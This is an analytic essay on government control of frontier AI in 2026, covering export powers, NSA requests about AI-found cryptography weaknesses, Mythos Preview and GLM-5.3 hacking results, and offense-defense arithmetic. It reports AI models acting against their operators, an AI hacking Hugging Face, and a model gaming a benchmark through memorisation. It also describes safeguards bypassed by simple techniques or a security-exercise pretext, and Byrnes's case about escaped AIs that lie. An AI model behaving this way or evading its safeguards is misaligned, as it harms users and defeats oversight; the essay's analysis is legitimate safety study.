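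The accord covers the five developers with the most compute, but only two of the five hyperscalers. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which own a little over a third of the world's AI compute, did not sign. A government that wanted to stop a dangerous job running on rented chips might have to contact one of those three.

It is unclear whether the accord will become law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving it legal force, but Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation and that Congress is at an impasse. States have filled some of the gap. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, for instance, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state.

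Governments can also set conditions as buyers. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for American national security systems must use encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Such conditions only bind companies that want the contract. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024), a Hoover Institution essay co-written by Eric Schmidt, proposes a partnership between governments and AI companies that covers land permits, electric power, chips and the defense of data centers. Developers trying to add gigawatts of capacity every year may care more about power and permits than about government contracts.

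Emergency powers go further. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a president make companies put government orders first and demand information from them, though most of these powers expire unless Congress renews them. President Biden's 2023 order, which Trump later revoked, used the Act to make developers report large training runs. There is no public record of a president using the Act to take over AI chips or stop a training run, so nobody knows how quickly a president could do either or whether courts would allow it.

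Finally, officials can simply ask companies to cooperate. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports for Axios that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows. He writes that it occasionally slows them and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If so, the voluntary system constrains companies much more than its written terms suggest. But VandeHei doesn't name the models or explain how officials got companies to comply. A company might agree because it wants contracts and export licenses, or because its own managers are worried. This kind of control is also hard for anyone outside the government to check.

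### China and the United Kingdom

China has more binding rules, but it wrote most of them to address other dangers. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms if the service could influence public opinion. The assessments deal largely with political content. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 also requires Chinese organizations to assist intelligence work, so officials could presumably demand a model before its release.

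Beijing has not used these powers to keep strong models away from rogue actors in other countries. It could have stopped Moonshot and Z.ai from publishing their models' weights, but it may value the influence that open models bring or consider the danger small.

Britain relies mostly on voluntary cooperation from developers. AISI tests models that developers choose to share, and no British law appears to require a developer to hand over a frontier model before release. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is American, and so are the other leading developers.

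| Power | United States | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Voluntary | Binding for many public services, mainly over content | Voluntary |
| Early access to models | Voluntary | Companies must assist intelligence agencies | Voluntary |
| Procurement | Binding on companies that want to sell | Binding on companies that want to sell | Binding on companies that want to sell |
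| Export law | Binding, with two Anthropic models restricted in June 2026 | Binding | Binding, but few frontier models to apply it to |
| Emergency powers | Binding once invoked | Binding once invoked | Binding once invoked, with limited reach over American companies |
| Informal requests | Not binding | Not binding on paper, but hard to refuse | Not binding |

### Zuckerberg's offer of early checkpoints

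Zuckerberg's August proposal to share checkpoints (copies of models still in training) would give governments earlier access than Trump's order asks for. He presents it as an alternative to a fixed review period. Meta would prefer close cooperation, with the timing decided case by case.

If a company finishes training three months before release, a government that receives a checkpoint halfway through training has well over three months to prepare, compared with at most 30 days under the order. Software repairs could begin as soon as the unfinished model found flaws that public models miss.

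But an early checkpoint may be much weaker than the finished model, because later reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable, as it apparently did for OpenAI's o3. Officials who tested only that checkpoint could miss the abilities that matter most. They would need new copies as training continued, and someone would have to protect every copy from theft.

Zuckerberg's plan also leaves open what happens when officials find something alarming. He accepts that some releases may need more time, but his plan gives the government no power to delay them.

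Zelikow and colleagues think officials need enough access to decide for themselves when to take extraordinary measures. They argue that governments must be able to evaluate the worst risks independently, rather than rely on companies to assess themselves. Some tests need classified information that a developer doesn't have. A government could, for example, ask a model to attack a copy of a secret military network. The government would need its own experts to run such tests, and VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the top models.

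Access doesn't help if a company ignores warnings from its staff. Duball describes a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before its AI hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Officials who hear only from executives may never learn of such concerns.

### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

The most revealing case so far concerns the mathematics of internet encryption. When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers usually agree on a secret key using a math problem that is easy to set but very hard to solve. The widely used RSA system, for instance, would fail if someone could quickly find the two large prime numbers that were multiplied to make a published number. Quantum computers might one day solve such problems, so governments have been moving to "post-quantum" standards built on different mathematics.

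During 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in some current cryptography while testing unreleased models. According to the companies' joint statement of 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), they promptly told the US government. VandeHei reports that private talks had been going on since the summer and that Google had also made some progress. The companies believed they could plausibly break encryption with enough compute, but they had not done so.

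This alarmed the NSA. On 3 December the New York Times reported that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research, and that it wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated with the agency. The report relied on people familiar with the matter, and neither the agency nor the companies confirmed or denied it at the time, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). VandeHei also reports a request to pause and adds that intelligence officials feared China could steal the work.

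The public heard about the danger in a confusing way. On Monday, 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on two of the new post-quantum standards. Independent cryptographers said it wasn't practical, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). Two days later, the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move faster to those same standards, citing recent discoveries that AI companies had disclosed privately. The NSA did not explain that these discoveries concerned the older cryptography, so many people confused them with Anthropic's attack.

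The same day, the NSA and two other agencies declared that there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Yet eight technology companies called for everyone to upgrade as soon as possible. Matthew Prince, chief executive of one of them, the internet security company Cloudflare, wrote that he had been briefed and could not give details. He advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the other common method, was affected (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Cryptocurrency prices fell sharply.

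Anthropic and OpenAI meant their joint statement on Saturday to calm people down. They confirmed the weaknesses but said that these posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards. They did not name any algorithms, disclose their methods or say when they made the discoveries. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They did not mention a pause or a request for one. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

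### Early warning worked

The arrangement worked fairly well as a warning system. Two competing companies found something that an enemy would have paid a great deal for, told the government before the public, and kept the details secret. If the talks began in the summer, officials had several months to check the findings and plan a response. Officials also consulted the companies on what to disclose and when.

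But the warning depended on the companies' good will. They could have kept quiet to protect a commercial secret, or published everything for the prestige. The government would also have heard nothing if the companies had not been testing their models' cryptographic abilities.

Replacing encryption also takes longer than a few months of notice would allow. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have plenty of money and experts, expect to finish moving their systems to new encryption in the first half of 2027. The US government has given its agencies until 2030, and Britain wants its highest-priority systems moved by the end of that year. If other developers caught up in the usual four to ten months, most organizations would still be using the old methods.

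If a practical attack takes an enormous amount of computation, as the companies' private estimate suggests, a criminal group could not carry it out even if it learned the method. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, also did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. This is some of the better evidence that the need for compute can keep dangerous capabilities out of rogue hands, at least those of ordinary criminals.

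States are a greater concern. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. Upgrading encryption in 2027 would not protect a message that a foreign intelligence service recorded in 2025, and a better algorithm could reduce the computation needed to read it.

### Command is harder to judge

The public record doesn't show whether the NSA could have stopped the research. The companies may have paused quietly, accepted some of the conditions or carried on. VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether all of them complied.

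Anthropic and OpenAI's statement leans toward continuing the research. The companies wrote that they test their models' cryptographic abilities because finding weaknesses early gives defenders time, and they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. However, limiting who can see the findings is close to the small, closed team that the NSA reportedly wanted, and a company could do that while still objecting to a pause.

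Officials seem to have relied on persuasion throughout, since none of the reports mentions a legal order. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and chair of the administration's task force on AI, wrote on 5 December that the companies must act responsibly "as they committed" in the White House accord. The government has announced no means of enforcing that commitment. The firmest requirement in the episode applied to buyers and sellers of national security equipment, who must meet the January deadline for new encryption.

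Both sides also wanted the details kept secret and the old cryptography replaced, and neither gained from a public quarrel. A harder test would be a model worth billions of dollars that the government wanted to block and the company wanted to sell. The June directive came closer to such a test, and the government gave way in less than three weeks.

Even if two companies had obeyed completely, the effect would have been limited, because Google had made progress on the same mathematics and the NSA has no authority over researchers in China. A pause would have kept the most advanced work out of thieves' reach for a while, but it would also have delayed American defenders in learning about further weaknesses.

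### Which governments are the leading ones?

Only the United States has legal power over all five of the developers with the most compute. China has power over DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and its other laboratories. Neither government can command the other's companies, so even if the United States stopped every American release, criminals could still download Moonshot's Kimi K3. People who make the argument often speak of "leading governments" as if they could act together.

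The United States and China have started to discuss AI but have little in writing. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for handling AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterward that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). In its account, China called for keeping AI under human control.

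Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this. A spoken understanding can still be useful, but the sides can later remember it differently.

None of these reported terms would oblige either government to keep strong models from nonstate actors, which was the purpose Bessent gave for the dialogue in May. A shared interest in stopping terrorists doesn't settle whether China should let its companies publish weights or whether America should sell China chips. An incident channel could still help if a criminal group used a Chinese model to attack hospitals in both countries. It would be much harder to use for something like the cryptographic findings, which American officials were trying to keep from China.

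Governments without frontier developers have to rely on what others tell them. When Britain warned of the cryptographic discovery, it was repeating a warning whose terms Washington had set, even though Britain is a close ally with its own code-breakers. Whitehouse said Britain had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He could confirm that it was new and valid, but referred questions to the NSA about who had made it and why the details were secret.

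Britain was less dependent in April 2026, when AISI itself tested a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The model solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, according to CyberScoop's *Here’s how cyber heavyweights in the US and UK are dealing with*. British officials could judge the danger from their own results because Anthropic had given them access. Zelikow and colleagues wanted a coalition of allied governments to share this kind of work. Ten countries and the European Union, but not China, had already agreed in 2024 to form a network of AI safety institutes.

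Countries outside such arrangements may get only the public version of a warning. In its advisory, the NSA told them to replace their encryption but not which algorithms were weak or how urgent the problem was. The NSA has a reason to be selective, because it spies on many of the governments that would benefit from knowing. One alternative is the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful models sold in Europe, wherever they are based, to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. But those duties mainly concern models on the European market, and the cryptographic findings came from unreleased models.

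## Does stronger AI protect against weaker AI?

A government that hears early about a dangerous capability still has to protect people once rogue actors have it too. Premise 6 is that the side with the stronger AI will manage this. That depends on the offense-defense balance, which is how much an attack in some domain costs compared with defending against it. If stopping a $1,000 attack costs $1 million, a defender with a hundred times the attacker's budget will still lose. But a poor defender with mediocre AI can be safe if it costs only $1,000 to stop a $1 million attack.

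The most evidence comes from hacking, where events in 2026 came close to testing the premise directly. Selected defenders got an unusually strong hacking model in April, and anyone could download a roughly similar one by the end of August.

### One hundred flaws

The following numbers are only illustrative. Suppose a computer system has 100 flaws, any one of which would let an attacker in. Defenders fix each flaw with a probability of 95%, and the attacker finds each one with a probability of 10%. A particular flaw is of use to the attacker only if the defenders left it open and the attacker found it, which has a probability of 5% × 10%, or 0.5%. If all the flaws are independent, the attacker's chance of getting in is

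1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.10)^100 ≈ 39%

Defenders who fix 99% of the flaws reduce this to about 10%, because they leave one flaw open on average instead of the five left open at 95%.

| Defenders fix | Attacker finds 10% | Attacker finds 20% | Attacker finds 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 39% | 63% | 92% |
| 99% | 10% | 18% | 39% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 2% | 5% |

A new AI model can help both defenders and attackers. If it lets defenders fix 99% of flaws instead of 95%, but also lets attackers find half of the remaining flaws instead of a tenth, the chance of a break-in is still 39%. Defenders gain only if the number of open flaws falls by a larger factor than the attackers' chance of finding each one rises.

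Unlike this system, many real ones have several layers of protection. An attacker who had to get through two systems like this one in a row would succeed only about 16% of the time. In practice, the two sides' discoveries also aren't independent. If both use the same model, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps defenders who look first if they install fixes quickly but hurts them if installation takes months.

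### Anthropic holds back Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and would have let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Another had gone undetected for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

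Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models before long, so it gave defenders a head start. Under Project Glasswing, it let 11 partners use Mythos Preview to look for security flaws in their own software and the open-source software they depend on. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

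The project eventually found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Anthropic's report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). That count doesn't show how many of the flaws the software's owners have fixed, or how many of the fixes users have installed.

### How large a leap was it?

Some security researchers thought Anthropic was exaggerating. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on several tests, and no catastrophe had followed its release. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and reached a different conclusion for each of two skills an attacker needs, finding a flaw and developing an exploit (a working way to take advantage of the flaw).

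Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in developing exploits. On Epoch's index, which combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks, it was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some testers who found the two models equally capable had used an early version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one Glasswing's members received. Others had used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

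The evidence about finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 notable organizations, the number of serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But those organizations had also started spending far more on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. The security start-up AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, though recognizing a flaw is easier than finding it in millions of lines of code.

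The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. Curl is among the most thoroughly checked programs, so this was a hard test, but the result suggests that older AI had already found nearly everything Mythos Preview could.

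In less heavily checked software, Mythos Preview's main advantage may have been that it raised fewer false alarms. If an engineer needs four hours to investigate each report, finding a real flaw takes 20 hours on average when one report in five is real, but only five hours when four in five are. The model's skill with exploits helped, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. That skill would also be the most useful one to an attacker, so it was reasonable to give the model to defenders first.

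By late June, the Australian writer Tom Uren thought open models had already overtaken the debate about whether to restrict Mythos Preview (*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, 2026). He took the Five Eyes' warning as a sign that the allied agencies no longer believed they could keep such abilities from malicious actors. But the best open model at that point was GLM-5.2, which CAISI rated level with Anthropic's older Opus 4.6. Defenders had two more months before a closer rival to Mythos Preview came out.

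### GLM-5.3 catches up, more or less

Z.ai announced that rival, GLM-5.3, on 14 August. GLM-5.3 used the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributed all of the improvement to more reinforcement learning and artificial practice environments, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Axios reports that the practice included cybersecurity tasks. A developer can therefore make a model much better at hacking within months, without paying to pretrain a new one.

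Z.ai gave selected security partners access to the model for two weeks before publishing the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, permanently require organizations to register before using their most capable hacking models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

Z.ai compared the model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June and which is modestly better than Mythos Preview.

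| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (triggering known flaws) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (progress toward a full exploit) | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym (full exploits within six hours) | 130 | 247 |

The near tie on CyberGym means little, because Epoch AI suspects that the best models have reached that test's practical ceiling. GLM-5.3 was well behind on the two harder tests.

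The gap between the models was smaller in Anthropic's own test. GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), according to Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*. Chance alone could easily produce that difference. Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never past those of the protected Claude models they tested. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits from this comparison. The result matters mainly for people who use GLM-5.3 through an online service, since anyone who runs the weights privately can train the refusals away.

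Government testers agreed that the model was a substantial step for open weights. CAISI ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for cyber capabilities in a 17 September assessment quoted by Fasano and colleagues. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that it was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) ("Chinese open AI GLM-5.3 has more than twice its predecessor's attack-code ability, finds IPA's AI safety body").

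Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, asked GLM-5.3 to carry out thirteen simulated multi-stage cyberattacks. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. It still trailed the leading closed models (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026).

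Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of all its runs on Irregular's benchmark, and Mythos 5 completed 36.7%. GLM-5.3 completed three of thirteen scenarios, or 23%, at least once. It may have failed those three on other tries, so its share of successful runs is at most 23% and probably much lower. The comparison is rough, but if Irregular used the same scenarios for all three models, GLM-5.3 was still behind Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back in April.

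Irregular also found that memorization may inflate scores on tests of finding software flaws. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code, but GLM-5.3 had often memorized the original code, which contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Closed models do the same, so both kinds of model may be worse at finding flaws in private software that they never saw in training.

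Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, and these results fit that lag better than they fit a claim of parity. But a rogue actor only needs to be able to exploit flaws that defenders have left open, which doesn't require parity with the best closed model.

### Attacks that start from a repair

Open-source developers often publish the code that fixes a flaw before users receive the update. Until the update arrives, attackers can study the fix to find a weakness that most users still have. Skilled hackers have long known this, but using a fix this way took time and expertise.

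In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this for an unsophisticated attacker. They targeted six versions of the Firefox browser released between 17 September and 26 October. They gave the model up to 48 hours per attempt and only information that had been public when each version came out.

GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions of Firefox. In a real attack, users could have had private files and saved passwords stolen just by opening a web page. The fastest success took 12 hours. Each success cost about $1,000 in compute, though Ament and colleagues had spent more than $100,000 in all, much of it on preliminary tests and a realistic offline copy of the environment. Even the full amount, at least $17,000 per version, is very little for an attack that could work on many of Firefox's 200 million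 users.

No provider's safeguards, including Z.ai's, stopped the researchers. They had described the work as a security exercise, but a criminal could make the same claim.

Similar attempts on Google's Chrome cost about as much but failed. Ament and colleagues warn that better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed. Firefox was also harder to attack than the clean score suggests. In the most recent versions, the model needed a second, unpublished flaw to get past the browser's other protections. The researchers reported that flaw to Mozilla, Firefox's developer, which fixed it on 27 October. The fix should make later attacks of this kind harder, much as a second layer lowered the odds in the example.

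Both browsers now ship updates every week. If a fix is public for a week before it ships, an attacker who needs two days to exploit it has five days left, plus however long each user takes to install the update. With daily updates, the fastest attack in the experiment would have had about half a day left and the slowest none. Ament and colleagues also suggest keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship. This would help with open-source programs, but AI is getting better at reconstructing code from finished software, and Mythos has already done this kind of work on Windows updates.

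Ament and colleagues showed experimentally that a freely available model can turn defenders' repairs into attacks before the repairs reach users. They don't claim to know how open models affect the overall balance between offense and defense.

### Black October

In October, serious flaws came to light in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. EconoTimes' *AI Speeds Software Bug Discovery, Narrowing Defenders’ Patch Window* (2026) reports that some operators in Europe and elsewhere took their sites offline from 21 October. Two days later, CNBC wrote of AI's "Black October". The phrase is used loosely: The Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* (2026) applies it to a wave of reported cyber incidents, while most of the firm numbers for 2026 concern disclosed flaws.

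*Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that researchers and companies had disclosed 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026 by 13 November, more than twice the total for all of 2025. The monthly count rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to Google's figures. Project Glasswing's 10,000 discoveries therefore amounted to about one month's disclosures at the August rate.

The number of flaws that hackers exploited is a better guide to harm than the number disclosed, because a disclosure doesn't mean a break-in happened and is normally part of getting a flaw fixed. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google*, The Record). Per month, that is an increase of about two-thirds. Disclosures appear to have grown faster, so attackers were probably exploiting more flaws but a smaller share of the known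 ones. Google's counts leave out attacks that nobody noticed.

Google's researchers attribute the rise in exploitation mainly to the fast, targeted use of high-risk flaws, rather than to a surge in attacks on flaws the software's makers didn't know about. They also found that hackers were getting better at using AI to study fixes, which is much like what GLM-5.3 did with Firefox.

Defenders had to do a lot of work to fix so many flaws, and their haste may have broken some systems. Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in its monthly update in July. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to install fixes for flaws Mythos had found. In November, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency within about a week, which Hendrix and Faler take as a sign that organizations were breaking systems in their hurry to repair them.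 If so, organizations can't just install every fix faster, because skipping tests causes failures too.

It isn't clear whether the worst is over. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, saw signs in early November that the surge in fixes had peaked. The same week, Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, warned of a "vulnerability tsunami" in a few months, with too little time to repair critical infrastructure. Torvalds mainly sees one large, well-staffed project, while Clinton's company has stronger unreleased models but also sells the means of defense.

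### What the head start bought

Glasswing's members had nearly five months with Mythos Preview before the public could download GLM-5.3. They used the time to find thousands of serious flaws in software that almost everyone relies on. A fix to Linux or a major browser protects anyone who installs it. Without the delay, attackers could have started searching for those flaws on the same day as defenders.

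Blanco reports that Nathan Lambert of Interconnects AI wrote on 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is only modest evidence that the defense had worked, because victims rarely learn which model an intruder used, and spies try not to be noticed. Criminals may also have needed more than a month to build the new model into their operations.

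Finding flaws no longer seems to be the main limit on defense. Someone has to confirm that each flaw is real, write a repair, test it, ship it and get it onto millions of machines. Suppose defenders find 99% of the flaws in a system, write good repairs for 95% of those, and install 90% of the repairs before an attack. They will have fixed

99% × 95% × 90% ≈ 85%

With 100 flaws and an attacker who finds 10% of them, the chance of a break-in is about 79%. Giving the defender a perfect flaw-finder would lower it only to 77%. Raising the share of fixes installed from 90% to 99% would lower it to about 50%, without better AI.

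AI can help with some of those later steps, such as writing and testing repairs. It helps much less when a hospital's scanner runs on software its maker no longer supports, or when a factory can stop its machines for maintenance only twice a year. Most organizations like these were not among the fifty or so with early access, and they couldn't have done much with a list of flaws anyway.

Access broadened in October, when Anthropic opened a three-tier program that lets qualified security professionals apply to use its strongest models with fewer restrictions. This should help them find more flaws and speed up the checking, but it could also lengthen the queue of repairs.

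The head start therefore helped, but less than might be expected from the number of discoveries. It gave the best-staffed software makers time to find and fix unknown flaws before attackers found them. Organizations that install updates late may have gained little, because attackers with GLM-5.3 could also use each published fix to learn about the flaw it repaired.

### More compute on the same model

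Zuckerberg expects defenders to beat attackers who use the same models, because the defenders will have more compute to run them on. Results for GLM-5.3 give some idea of how much extra running time helps. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that the model completed 105 ExploitGym tasks with two hours for each and 130 with six, so tripling the time produced 24% more successes. Mythos 5 completed 247 with six hours per task.

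If each further tripling of the time added 25 tasks, GLM-5.3 would need about 170 times as long to match Mythos 5, or six weeks per task. This is a crude extrapolation from two points, and time is an imperfect measure of compute because a developer can also run many attempts in parallel. But it suggests that a better model helps far more on hard exploits than a few extra chips do. That favors holding strong models back over sharing them and relying on greater numbers.

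Searching for flaws is easier to divide among many copies. Suppose each scan of a program has an independent 10% chance of finding any given flaw. An attacker who runs one scan finds 10% of the flaws. A defender needs 29 scans to find 95% and 44 to find 99%, and a cloud company could run thousands. In practice, returns would diminish faster because the flaws that survive many scans are the difficult ones, as the curl maintainers' experience suggests. Still, concentrated compute helps defenders most in this search, and a large company could scan for small ones.

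After that, extra chips help much less, because they can't shorten a test that has to run for a week on real equipment or make a hospital willing to restart its computers.

Attackers also need few resources. At $1,000 per exploit, a gang with $100,000 could develop a hundred, and it can use each one on every machine that hasn't had the update. A company with a thousand times the gang's compute is still vulnerable if it hasn't fixed the relevant flaw.

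Defenders can also use AI to watch their networks and remove intruders. A large advantage in compute could help a great deal here, because a company could have a model examine every unusual login, while an attacker has to avoid being noticed at each step. This is one of the most promising ways for stronger AI to beat weaker AI, but researchers have measured attack much more than defense. Only one of the roughly fifteen benchmarks in Epoch AI's index is explicitly about defense. It comes from Microsoft and tests whether models can turn threat reports into rules for detecting those threats. AISI measures attacks on simulated networks that have no active defenders.

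### Why biology is harder

A lead in AI may protect less well against a new disease than against a cyberattack. The main reason is that a software company can send a repair to 200 million browsers in a day, but no one can vaccinate 200 million people that quickly.

Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome in January 2020, but American regulators didn't authorize it until that December. Clinical trials, manufacturing and approval took up nearly all of those eleven months, so a perfect AI designer would have saved only a few days. AI might speed up parts of those stages too, but a trial still has to wait to see whether volunteers fall ill.

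Governments and vaccine developers have since set themselves the goal of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Even that could be too slow. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that 100 people have a disease when doctors first identify it and that the number of people infected doubles every five days. After 100 days, it has doubled 20 times:

100 × 2^20 ≈ 105 million infections

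A stronger AI that cut ten days off the work would reduce infections to about 26 million. But if masks, clean air and distancing had slowed the doubling time to 20 days, only 3,200 people would be infected by day 100. Slowing the spread prevents far more infections than faster research does, and it depends largely on equipment that people have to make and install before anyone knows they will need it.

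Attackers also need materials, equipment and laboratory skills, and an AI's advice doesn't supply all of these. Governments can defend against attacks by controlling materials, for example by having companies that make synthetic DNA check their customers and orders. These checks may need some AI, but not the strongest in the world.

A better model could also help detect an outbreak sooner or choose among existing treatments. But once someone has acted on a weaker model's advice, the leaders' advantage in biology would mostly help limit the damage.

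### Byrnes, Buterin and the rules of defense

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued for doubting that people could rely on good AIs to stop ones that had escaped human control, even if the good ones came first and had more resources. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Byrnes was writing about AIs acting on their own rather than criminals using a chatbot.

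One of his reasons is that destroying things is often easier than protecting them. Another is that a good AI's owners want it to obey the law, respect property and ask permission, while a dangerous AI can steal, lie and ignore harm to bystanders. People may also not trust even a well-behaved AI enough to let it do what an effective defense would require, especially if that meant drastic measures before any attack.

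The events of 2026 offer a mild example. A model that could break into a hospital's server could in principle also repair it. Breaking in to make the repair would be a crime in most countries, and few hospitals would welcome it. The repair therefore has to wait for the hospital's own staff, and an attacker with the same model could break in before they finish.

Byrnes's argument is weaker where the law favors the defender. A good AI's owners can buy chips openly, call the police and share warnings with competitors, while a criminal has to hide and a rogue AI would have to find computers to run on. Restrictions slow defenders down, but defenders may still win. How much the delay matters depends on how quickly the attack does its damage, so the argument is strongest for a fast-spreading disease and weaker for a long campaign of fraud.

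Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, took a more hopeful view in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a superhuman AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons around 2030. Buterin objected that the scenario gives the leading AI several years of astonishing technology while leaving everyone else's defenses much as they are today.

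In such a world, he argued, people would also have better defenses. They could filter the air in buildings, kill germs with ultraviolet light, detect infections early and produce treatments quickly. They could write much more secure software, and use personal AI assistants to protect themselves from manipulation. AI somewhat weaker than the attacker's could provide all this. Buterin reasoned that if the strongest AI can cover the countryside with factories and solar farms by 2030, the second strongest can surely put sensors, lamps and filters into buildings by then.

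This is a good objection to any scenario in which only one side improves. It also fits the epidemic calculation, in which clean air did more than faster vaccine design. Its weakness is that it assumes people will install the defenses in time. Air filters have existed for decades, yet most buildings still don't have good ones. Many Firefox users were exposed to flaws that its developers had already fixed. Buterin shows that adequate defenses may be technically possible with weaker AI, but Byrnes gives reasons why societies might not adopt them.

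They disagree more about timing and institutions than about whose model is stronger. If Byrnes is right, holding most of the compute may not be enough to stop an attacker with much less. If Buterin is right, defenders don't need the strongest AI as long as good defensive technology is widespread. Protection would then be a much weaker reason to let a few companies or governments hold most of the compute.

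## What if the holders of the compute are the danger?

In 2024 Hamza Tariq Chaudhry answered Zuckerberg's argument by pointing out that not all large actors are benevolent. He told TIME that the most authoritarian states would probably use models like Llama to hold on to power. He also expected AI-powered cyberattacks and disinformation to do much more harm in poor countries with young institutions.

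Chaudhry had governments in mind, but the assumption that the holders of the compute are not rogue can be wrong for other reasons. A few people inside a company or a government could use its AI to seize power. The AI could also act against the wishes of the company running it, as some models did in 2026.

### How a small group could seize power

People who seize power by force have always needed many others to help them. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, members of parliament got past the soldiers around the building and within hours voted to end martial law. The Constitutional Court later partly credited soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

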